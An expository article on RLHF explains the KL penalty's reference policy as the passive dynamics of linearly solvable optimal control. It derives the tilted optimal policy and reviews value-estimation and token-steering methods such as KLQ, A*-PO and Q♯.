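# The reference model in KL-regularized RLHF viewed as passive dynamics

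## Passive dynamics, the KL penalty and the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to produce text people prefer. Developers collect human judgments of the model's outputs, fit a scoring function (the reward) to those judgments, and train the model to score well. They usually also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed model, the *reference policy*. This is normally the pretrained language model or a version of it fine-tuned on example answers.

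Control theorists had already solved a problem with the same structure. In their problem, a physical system's *passive dynamics* are how it moves when the controller does nothing, and the controller is penalized for every departure from that motion. The penalty has the same formula as the one in RLHF, with the passive dynamics in place of the reference policy. Passive dynamics have a plain meaning, but it is much less clear whether a pretrained language model has a comparable one.

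### Decisions, costs and divergences

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of repeated choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states $x$, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state $x'$ given the present state and action, and a cost for every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The *value function* $v(x)$ is the expected total cost from state $x$ onward under the best policy. Work on language models uses rewards, which are costs with the sign flipped.

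The value function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the smallest achievable sum of the immediate cost and the expected value of the next state. For most control problems of practical interest, nobody can solve this equation exactly. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) attributes this to the large number of states and to the minimum over actions, which makes the equation highly nonlinear. The framework it surveys removes the second difficulty by defining the control cost as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

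The KL divergence of a distribution $u$ from a distribution $p$ is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, taken under $u$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)=\sum_i u(i)\,\log\frac{u(i)}{p(i)}.$$

The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If $p$ is a fair coin and $u$ is a coin that lands heads 27% of the time, the divergence of $u$ from $p$ is $0.27\log(0.27/0.5)+0.73\log(0.73/0.5)$, about 0.11 nats. If $u$ never lands heads, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is not symmetric. If $u$ is the fair coin and $p$ is the coin that never lands heads, the divergence is infinite, because $u$ sometimes lands heads and $p$ gives heads zero probability.

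### A system left to itself

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, introduced a class of decision problems in which the controller has no menu of actions. It chooses the distribution over next states, $u(x'|x)$, directly. The cost of a step is

$$q(x)+\mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ is a state cost, free to take any form, and $p(x'|x)$ is the passive dynamics. The second term is the KL control cost. Without it the problem would be trivial, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out, since the controller would simply put all its probability on the cheapest state. One restriction goes with the price: where $p(x'|x)=0$, the controller must set $u(x'|x)=0$ as well. It can make a rare transition common but cannot create one that the passive dynamics exclude. The formula enforces this by itself, because a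 forbidden transition would cost an infinite amount.

*Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the trade-off between state cost and control cost with a coin. Heads has a state cost of 1, tails has none, and the passive dynamics are a fair coin. Leaving the coin alone gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time removes the state cost but adds a control cost of 0.69. The total is lowest when heads comes up 27% of the time, with a state cost of 0.27 and a control cost of 0.11, or 0.38 in all. The optimal policy still allows some heads because each further reduction in their probability adds more control cost than the one before.

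These problems are called linearly solvable MDPs (LMDPs) because exponentiating the value function makes their Bellman equation linear.

A pendulum illustrates the physical idea behind passive dynamics. Without control, it moves under gravity, friction and small random knocks, which determine a distribution over its position and velocity a moment later. A motor at the pivot shifts that distribution, which takes energy. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) interprets passive dynamics the same way for balancing a pole on a cart. For navigation on a grid, where physics plays little or no part, it suggests a random walk as the passive dynamics because an agent can move only a limited distance in one step.

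The link between energy and KL divergence is exact in a standard case. Suppose the random knocks spread the pendulum's next velocity in a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the motor moves the centre of the curve by $d$ without changing its width. The KL divergence between the two curves is $d^2/2s^2$. A push of one standard deviation gives a divergence of half a nat and a push of two gives 2 nats, so the divergence grows with the square of the push, as engineers' energy penalties usually do. For a given push, it shrinks as the noise grows. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, an early paper in this line, concludes that control carries a larger penalty in directions with little noise than in noisy ones.

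This is odd as engineering, since a real motor does not use less current when random disturbances are larger. It follows from the condition that makes these problems solvable. Dvijotham and Todorov state this condition as the interchangeability of noise and control, meaning that anything the controller can bring about could also happen by chance, however improbably, and vice versa. For the pendulum, the random knocks must therefore act on velocity, as the motor does. The motor changes position only through velocity, so random jolts applied directly to position would break the condition. A pendulum with no noise has only one possible next state, and any push away from that state has infinite cost. *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (2017) makes the general observation that a system that is deterministic under its passive dynamics stays deterministic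 under control.

The framework therefore suits systems whose behaviour is already spread over many outcomes without control, such as a language model, which gives some probability to every possible next word.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts with an ordinary language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or fragment of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers pretrain the model on a large body of text and then, in most versions, fine-tune it on human-written examples of good answers (the supervised step).

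In the second step people compare answers. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes, and easier to give than marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that in early experiments people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. To turn comparisons into a reward, developers assume the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

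$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and a response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance of being chosen. A second neural network, the reward model, learns values of $r$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero of the scale. Ziegler and colleagues, who asked people to pick the best of four answers and used the four-way version of the formula, set the zero by convention. They rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over answers sampled from the original language model. The human judgments were noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers themselves agreed on the best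 of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

The third step trains the model, now called the policy $\pi$, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. In practice the training algorithm scores each sampled answer with $r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, whose average is the objective above.

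Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It rewards variety in the outputs and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because people judged only whether a story continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and relevant. When the researchers removed the penalty from a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model continued a passage of fiction with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and gave the same string on a second try.

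They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards only variety. The two continuations now differed from each other but were still incoherent. An entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty whose reference gives every string of a fixed length the same probability. So the experiment in effect changed the reference from a language model to a uniform distribution, and the continuations lost their coherence with that change.

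For the human-judged style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence from the reference at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, over continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a continuation sampled from the tuned model is on average (taking the geometric mean) about 22,000 times more likely under that model than under the reference, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

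### Which policy the penalty refers to

In the simplest run, the same model serves as the reference, supplies the starting weights for training, and writes the answers that people compare. Different models can fill these roles, so we should not justify an interpretation of the reference by appealing to either of the other two roles.

The starting weights do not appear in the objective, so two runs with the same reward, $\beta$ and reference have the same optimum wherever they begin. But real runs stop short of the optimum, so the starting weights can affect the result. In a controlled test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after two million training samples, which longer training largely closed. In their summarization experiments, models tuned straight from the pretrained network copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit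 posts and 98% on news articles, while models tuned from a supervised summarizer did so 6% and 30% of the time. Their method starts the policy at the reference, so these models differed in both starting weights and reference, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

The KL penalty is also easy to confuse with a limit built into the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO limits how far an update moves the policy from the version that generated the current batch of samples. Because that version changes from batch to batch, many small updates can still move the policy arbitrarily far from the reference policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) makes this distinction when it compares its fixed prior with Ψ-learning, an earlier method that penalizes distance from the previous iteration's policy. Ψ-learning's penalty limits each update but leaves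 the original goal of maximizing reward in place, whereas a penalty toward a fixed reference changes that goal.

Whether the KL penalty keeps the reward model reliable depends partly on which policy produced the comparison data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference as both a language prior and a trust region that keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model was trained. The reference can serve as that trust region only if it, or a policy close to it, wrote those answers. It did in the offline runs of Ziegler and colleagues. In their online runs, people kept comparing new samples from the changing policy, and the developers retrained the reward model on them, while the penalty was still measured against the original model. If the comparisons come from an unrelated model, staying near the reference does not guarantee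 that the policy stays near the reward model's training data.

For the style tasks, the reference was a modified version of the pretrained model. It had been pretrained on web pages and fine-tuned on books. The developers then lowered its sampling temperature to 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, to improve sample quality. The KL penalty was measured against this adjusted model.

### From control theory to language models

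According to Dvijotham and Todorov, the exponential change of variables has a long history in physics, and Fleming and Mitter first applied it to control, by way of a filtering problem. For over thirty years after that, nobody used it to solve control problems. In 2005, Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* used it to turn the nonlinear equation of a class of continuous-time problems into a linear one that can be solved by averaging over random trajectories. Todorov arrived at the discrete-time version independently in 2006 and developed it further in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009). Researchers soon also studied the inverse problem of inferring a system's costs from its behaviour, which requires knowing the passive dynamics beforehand.

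Jaques and colleagues applied the idea to sequence models in a paper released in 2016 and published at a conference in 2017. They trained a neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, kept a fixed copy of it, and trained a second copy on a reward based on rules of music theory, minus its KL divergence from the fixed copy. The share of notes in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63% to nearly zero. They call the method "KL control" and cite Todorov, Kappen and their successors for it.

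Jaques and colleagues had a different reason for the penalty, though. They wanted to preserve what the pretrained network had learned about real melodies while training it on a reward they admit is incomplete. Their argument doesn't require the network to represent what a composer would do without trying. In the control problems, by contrast, the passive dynamics describe how a system moves on its own, and departing from them takes effort.

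Ziegler and colleagues (2019) credit the KL constraint to two papers by Jaques and her co-authors, and cite neither Todorov nor Kappen from the control literature. They also give the form of the optimal policy (the reference reweighted toward high-reward answers) without a derivation or a source. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) noticed this omission and supplied a proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They also described the penalties of Jaques, Ziegler and several later RLHF papers as variations of KL control, citing Todorov and Kappen.

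## How KL-penalized fine-tuning becomes linearly solvable control

To derive the optimal policy in RLHF, we can solve Todorov's control problem for an arbitrary state cost and arbitrary passive dynamics, then substitute text for the states and the reference policy for the passive dynamics.

### The linear Bellman equation

With the KL control cost written out, the Bellman equation for Todorov's problem is

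$$v(x)=\min_{u}\Big[q(x)+\sum_{x'}u(x'|x)\Big(\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)}+v(x')\Big)\Big].$$

The first term in the round brackets is a logarithm, and the two terms combine if the value is written as a logarithm too. Define the *desirability* of a state as $z(x)=\exp(-v(x))$, which is high where the remaining cost is low. Then $v(x')=-\log z(x')$, and the round brackets become

$$\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}.$$

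This looks like the log-ratio in a KL divergence, except that the products $p(x'|x)z(x')$ do not sum to one over next states. Their sum, $G(x)=\sum_{x'}p(x'|x)z(x')$, is the expected desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing the products by $G(x)$ turns them into a proper distribution and leaves a term $-\log G(x)$ over:

$$v(x)=q(x)-\log G(x)+\min_{u}\mathrm{KL}\Big(u(\cdot|x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{p(\cdot|x)\,z(\cdot)}{G(x)}\Big).$$

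Only the divergence depends on $u$, and it vanishes when $u$ equals the distribution on the right, so

$$u^*(x'|x)=\frac{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}{\sum_{x''}p(x''|x)\,z(x'')},\qquad z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'|x)\,z(x').$$

The equation for $z$ is the linear Bellman equation. It is linear because each unknown desirability is only multiplied by a fixed number. In a state where the process ends, there is no next state, so $z(x)=e^{-q(x)}$.

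We can check this with the coin from the previous section. Heads has a state cost of 1 and therefore a desirability of $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, while tails has a desirability of 1. The expected desirability under a fair coin is 0.68. The optimal probability of heads is $0.5\times0.37/0.68$, or 27%, and the minimum total cost is $-\log 0.68$, or 0.38. Both match the earlier figures.

In an ordinary MDP, the values and the best actions depend on each other, so algorithms usually alternate between computing them. In a linearly solvable MDP, the Bellman equation no longer contains a minimum over actions. When the process runs until it reaches a terminal state, the desirabilities of all the other states solve a single system of linear equations. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) gives an explicit matrix formula for the solution.

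### Text as a control problem

When a language model writes a response, the state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and choosing token $a$ appends it to give the next state $sa$. Each token leads to exactly one next state, and different tokens lead to different states, so choosing a distribution over tokens is the same as choosing one over next states. (Text that comes from outside, such as a user's reply, would need separate treatment.) *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which applies this kind of control to planning in the brain, starts from the same one-to-one match between actions and next states, with mazes as its example.

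Dividing the RLHF objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a cost to minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Since token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Taking the expectation under $\pi$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

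The model therefore incurs a KL control cost at every token and a state cost of $-r(x,y)/\beta$ when the response is finished. This equality holds only if later tokens count as much as earlier ones, as they do in RLHF. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* proves more generally that, in linearly solvable control, the step-by-step problem is equivalent to the problem over whole trajectories.

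With no state cost before the end, the linear Bellman equation becomes

$$z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,z(sa),\qquad z(y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\ \text{for a finished response}.$$

The desirability of a prefix is the average desirability of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the reference's probabilities. Applying the equation again to each longer prefix, until every continuation has ended, gives

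$$z(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,s\big].$$

One could estimate the desirability $z(s)$ of a partial answer $s$ by sampling many completions from the reference policy and averaging their exponentiated scores. This procedure doesn't use the optimal policy, even though $\beta\log z(s)$ is the value of the partial answer under that policy.

The formula for $u^*$ gives the optimal probability of each token:

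$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,\frac{z(sa)}{z(s)}.$$

A token becomes more likely than under the reference if it raises the desirability of the text and less likely if it lowers it. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these expressions over its tokens. The desirability of each intermediate prefix appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so all of them cancel except the last and the first:

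$$\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{z(y)}{z(x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=z(x).$$

This is the policy that Ziegler and colleagues stated. Multiplying the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizing is called *tilting*. The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is the desirability of the bare prompt. Dvijotham and Todorov give the same formula for physical systems. They write the optimal probability of a trajectory as its passive probability times the exponential of minus its total state cost, divided by the desirability of the starting state.

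| Linearly solvable control | Fine-tuning a language model |
|---|---|
| State $x$ | Prompt and tokens so far, $s$ |
| Next state $x'$ | The same text plus one token, $sa$ |
| Passive dynamics $p(x'\mid x)$ | Reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ |
| Controlled transition $u(x'\mid x)$ | Trained policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| State cost before the end | 0 |
| State cost at the end | $-r(x,y)/\beta$ |
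| Value $v(x)$, a cost | $-V(s)/\beta$, where $V(s)$ is the best achievable reward minus penalty |
| Desirability $z(x)$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid s]$ |
| Desirability of the starting state | Normalizing constant $Z(x)$ |

A derivation that ignores tokens reaches the same policy sooner. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, treat the entire response as one choice and rewrite the objective as a divergence from the tilted distribution. Written out in full, with the constant kept, the identity is

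$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The optimal policy scores $\beta\log Z(x)$, and any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal one. The token-by-token derivation adds a value for every unfinished answer, which a model needs to choose its next token.

### Four responses worked through

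Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each either *a* or *b*, and $\beta=1$. The reference policy starts with *a* 80% of the time. After *a* it is equally likely to write either token, and after *b* it writes another *b* 10% of the time. The reward is $\log 20$, about 3, for the response *bb* and zero for every other response.

| Response | Reference probability | $e^{r}$ | Product | Optimal probability |
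|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.290 |
| *ab* | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.290 |
| *ba* | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.130 |
| *bb* | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.290 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.38 | 1.000 |

Solving the linear Bellman equation backwards from the end gives the same answer. After *a*, both completions have a desirability of 1, so $z(a)=1$. After *b*, $z(b)=0.9\times1+0.1\times20=2.9$. At the prompt, $Z=0.8\times1+0.2\times2.9=1.38$.

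The optimal policy starts with *b* with probability $0.2\times2.9/1.38$, or 42%, up from 20%. After *b*, it writes another *b* with probability $0.1\times20/2.9$, or 69%, up from 10%. The probability of *bb* is the product of the two, 0.29, as in the table. After *a*, it still chooses either token with probability 50%, because nothing that follows can affect the reward.

The tilt preserves the reference model's probability ratio between any two responses with equal rewards, whatever the value of $\beta$. The responses *aa* and *ba* have equal rewards, so *aa* remains 2.2 times as likely as *ba*. The highest-reward response ends up no more likely than *aa*, because its reward factor of 20 only just makes up for its low probability under the reference.

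The identity above gives each policy a score. The untrained reference has an expected reward of 0.06 and no penalty, so its score is 0.06. A policy that always writes *bb* has a reward of 3.00 but a penalty of $\log 50$, or 3.91, so its score is $-0.92$, lower than the reference's. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.87 and a penalty of 0.55, so its score is 0.32, which is $\log 1.38$. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor of 20 and raises the optimal policy's probability of writing *bb* to 89%, while doubling $\beta$ reduces it to 8%.

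### The same structure in Q-functions

Reinforcement learning researchers usually express these quantities through a *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, the best achievable total from state $s$ onward after taking action $a$. A "soft" Q-function belongs to a problem that also rewards randomness or penalizes divergence from a reference. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the problem of generating text in this form. They split the KL penalty into two parts: a bonus for the entropy of the policy, and a reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)$ for each token. Before the last token, where the reward model gives nothing, their Bellman equation is

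$$Q^*(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)+V^*(sa),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},$$

and the optimal policy is $\pi^*(a|s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$. At the last token the reward takes the place of $V^*(sa)$. Substituting $V^*=\beta\log z$ gives back the linear Bellman equation, so the two are the same equation in different variables.

Rafailov and colleagues point out a mismatch in standard RLHF, which fits the reward model to whole responses but then trains the policy and its values token by token. Both views give the same optimal policy because the intermediate desirabilities cancel. They also conclude that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for *some* token-level reward. A model turns a list of scores (logits) into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them, and the formula for $\pi^*$ does the same with $Q^*$. One can therefore read the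 logits as Q-values and work backwards to a reward, although adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix changes the reward without changing the policy. Solving for the reward in this way also leads to the implicit rewards of direct preference optimization.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use a different convention, in which the reference's log-probability stays outside the Q-function:

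$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)=\beta\log z(sa)$. In the four-response example, the first-token values for *a* and *b* are 0 and 1.06 under this convention, and $-0.22$ and $-0.54$ under that of Rafailov and colleagues. The ranking reverses because the second pair includes how rarely the reference model writes *b*. Both conventions give a prompt value of 0.32 and a 42% probability of starting with *b*. Readers need to know which convention produced a Q-value before using it to judge how good a token is.

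Brown and colleagues built a training algorithm, KLQ, on their version. They define the Q-function as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a learned value for the prefix, and train it to match estimates of the remaining reward minus penalties. Because the Q-function is defined in terms of the policy, updating it also updates the policy, and KLQ needs no separate policy objective. This definition also lets Q-learning for text start from a competent language model. The policy starts equal to the reference, so the log-ratio is zero and only the value has to be learned from scratch.

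KLQ's idealized updates provably match those of a modified PPO with penalties that keep the policy close to both the fixed reference and its own previous version. The second penalty has strength $\beta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a setting that makes the updates more cautious as it falls below 1. The experiments all used $\alpha=1$, which makes the second penalty zero and leaves only the penalty tied to the fixed reference.

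Brown and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and to reply in single-turn dialogues. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards with similar divergences from the reference, even though the default settings had previously been tuned for PPO. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, KLQ's outputs did better than PPO's at every penalty strength tested. That result is tentative because each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the outputs shown in both orders, and the plotted intervals are wide even though they cover only 80%. The experiments are stronger evidence that KLQ is a workable alternative to PPO than that it is better.

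### Estimating values by sampling the reference

In standard reinforcement learning, the value of a state depends on how the policy will behave later, so the training target moves as the policy improves. The desirability is an expectation under the reference, which never changes. For a prompt, the optimal value is

$$V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

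and developers can estimate it before any training begins.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this for mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their method, A*-PO, first samples eight answers per problem from the reference and replaces the expectation with their average, which gives an estimate $\hat V(x)$. It then trains the policy on one new answer per problem at a time, minimizing

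$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2.$$

If the estimate is exact, the optimal policy makes this error zero for every answer, which follows from taking the logarithm of the tilting formula. PPO, by contrast, trains a second network to estimate the values of the current policy. GRPO estimates them by comparing several new answers to the same problem. REBEL is an earlier regression method that processes two answers at once.

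Brantley and colleagues report the following results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They measure accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory (%) | KL from reference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | – | 62.8 |
| PPO | 20.53 | 92.81 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
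| GRPO | 20.15 | 77.82 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| REBEL | 14.67 | 98.77 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
| A*-PO | 11.01 | 76.57 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

The training time for A*-PO includes the initial sampling. A*-PO consistently saves computing time, but its accuracy advantage does not hold for smaller models, where GRPO was slightly ahead at 1.5 billion parameters and REBEL at three billion. In a test with much longer answers, A*-PO took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, with almost the same average accuracy as PPO (21.6% and 21.5%).

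These results are weaker evidence for the control formula than they seem, because the experiments used a penalty strength of $\beta=1/2$ to estimate the value and $\beta=1/1000$ for training, and the optimal value depends on $\beta$. Take a problem that the reference solves half the time. With $\beta=1/2$ its value is about 0.72, so the training target for a correct answer is $1-0.72=0.28$. Matching that target with $\beta=1/1000$ would require a log-ratio of about 280 nats, but the total probability of the correct answers can at most double, so no policy can bring the error to zero.

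The update still makes sense as an approximate policy-gradient step. With $\beta$ so small, the log-ratio term is negligible next to the other term, so each step raises an answer's probability roughly in proportion to $r-\hat V$. Here $\hat V$ is a baseline that separates better-than-expected answers from worse ones. Brantley and colleagues show that $\hat V$ approaches the reference's average score as the first penalty strength grows. As that strength shrinks, $\hat V$ approaches 1 if any sampled answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Accuracy improved as they lowered the first penalty strength to 1/8, but they warn that going lower may make the baseline too optimistic. The reference samples supplied a useful baseline, but the experiments did not find the optimum of a single KL-penalized objective.

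### Steering each token

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, apply the formula to individual tokens and leave the reference model's weights alone. They train a smaller network to predict the distribution of rewards when the reference completes a given prefix. For mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1, this is just the probability $p(s,a)$ that the reference will reach a correct answer after writing token $a$. The desirability follows immediately:

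$$z(sa)=1+p(s,a)\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

At each step, the system multiplies the reference model's token probabilities by this number and renormalizes. The network's prediction does not depend on the penalty strength $\beta$, so developers can change $\beta$ at inference time without retraining.

Earlier methods, including controlled decoding (CD), also steer the reference with predictions about its own completions, but they use the expected reward, $p(s,a)$. They multiply each token's probability by $e^{p(s,a)/\beta}$, so they average rewards before exponentiating, whereas the optimal policy requires exponentiating first. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the reference gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets nothing, for an expected reward of 0.05. As $\beta$ approaches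 zero, CD always goes left, while the optimal policy goes right because it can then steer toward the reward of 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the right branch has an optimal value of 0.70, seven times that of the left.

The order of operations also affects how far the policy moves from the reference. Suppose the reference has a 90% chance of reaching a correct answer after one token and a 50% chance after another. At $\beta=0.1$, the default setting used by Zhou and colleagues, CD multiplies the ratio of the first token's reference probability to the second's by $e^4$, about 55. The optimal policy multiplies it by 1.8, the ratio of the two chances. With a small $\beta$ and a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy is close to the reference policy conditioned on ending with a correct answer.

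The measured divergences fit this pattern. Q♯ was modestly more accurate than CD and stayed much closer to the reference model. On grade-school word problems (the GSM8K benchmark), Q♯ raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4% with a KL divergence of 2.65, while CD reached 77.8% with a divergence of 6.39. On the harder MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 43.9% to 46.7% with Q♯ (divergence 8.69) and to 45.3% with CD (divergence 26.8). The steering network had only one billion parameters, and one of the same size also raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%.

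In a planning puzzle on a star-shaped graph, several paths lead out from a central node, and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end, a shortcut that succeeds one time in five when there are five paths. Two methods that update the policy's weights, REINFORCE and RPO, left accuracy at that level or below, and direct preference optimization drove it to zero. Q♯ and CD came close to perfect accuracy. The pretrained model already wrote the right path often enough for a separate network to learn which first steps succeed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the policy-based methods failed because transformers have difficulty unlearning the shortcut.

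In Q♯, the current steered policy generates the beginning of each training example and the reference completes it, although the formula would permit sampling from the reference alone. Because the reference completes the answer, the target stays fixed at what the reference would achieve. The steered beginnings train the network on prefixes it will encounter in use, many of which the reference would rarely generate. A second round of this procedure raised validation accuracy by about one percentage point on each benchmark, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

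### The price of rare successes

Linearity determines what has to be estimated, but an accurate estimate can still take many samples, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ may depend mostly on responses that the reference model rarely generates. In the four-response example, *bb* contributes 0.40 of the total of 1.38 but appears in only one sample in fifty. Eight samples have an 85% chance of not including *bb*, in which case the estimate of $Z$ is exactly 1. If *bb* appears once, the estimate is 3.4. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of $Z$ would take about 370 samples.

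Taking the logarithm biases the estimate. With eight samples, the estimate of $\log Z$ averages about 0.19, against a true value of 0.32, because the many samples that miss *bb* lower the logarithm by more than the occasional hit raises it. More samples reduce both the bias and the scatter.

When the reward is 0 or 1 and $\beta$ is small, the number of samples needed for a given relative error in $z$ is roughly proportional to $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the reference's success rate. A problem that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts therefore needs about a thousand times as many samples as one it solves half the time. The guarantees in both papers have the same dependence on $p$. Zhou and colleagues' error bound for right-or-wrong rewards includes the average of $(1-p)/p$ and the largest value of $1/p$. They consider it a strength that the bound has no term that grows exponentially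 as $\beta$ shrinks, but the bound becomes useless where $p$ approaches zero.

Brantley and colleagues have to assume that the reference model solves every problem with at least some minimum probability. The value-estimation term in their bound depends on the smaller of two numbers, the inverse of that probability and $e^{1/\beta}-1$. The number of samples needed to hold this term constant grows with the square of the smaller number. With $\beta=1/2$, the second number is only 6.4, however rare correct answers are. A large penalty makes the value easier to estimate by making rare successes count for less, which helps to explain why they use one in the first stage.

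In their experiments, accuracy stopped improving noticeably beyond eight samples per problem. That finding depends on the problems and on the penalty strength. If the reference solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight samples are wrong 66% of the time, and the estimated value is then zero, the same as for a problem it can never solve. Brantley and colleagues tried removing every problem with no correct sample, reasoning that further training was unlikely to solve such problems. With eight samples, this cut training time by 28% and slightly improved test accuracy, but it also excluded some problems that the reference could have solved with more attempts.

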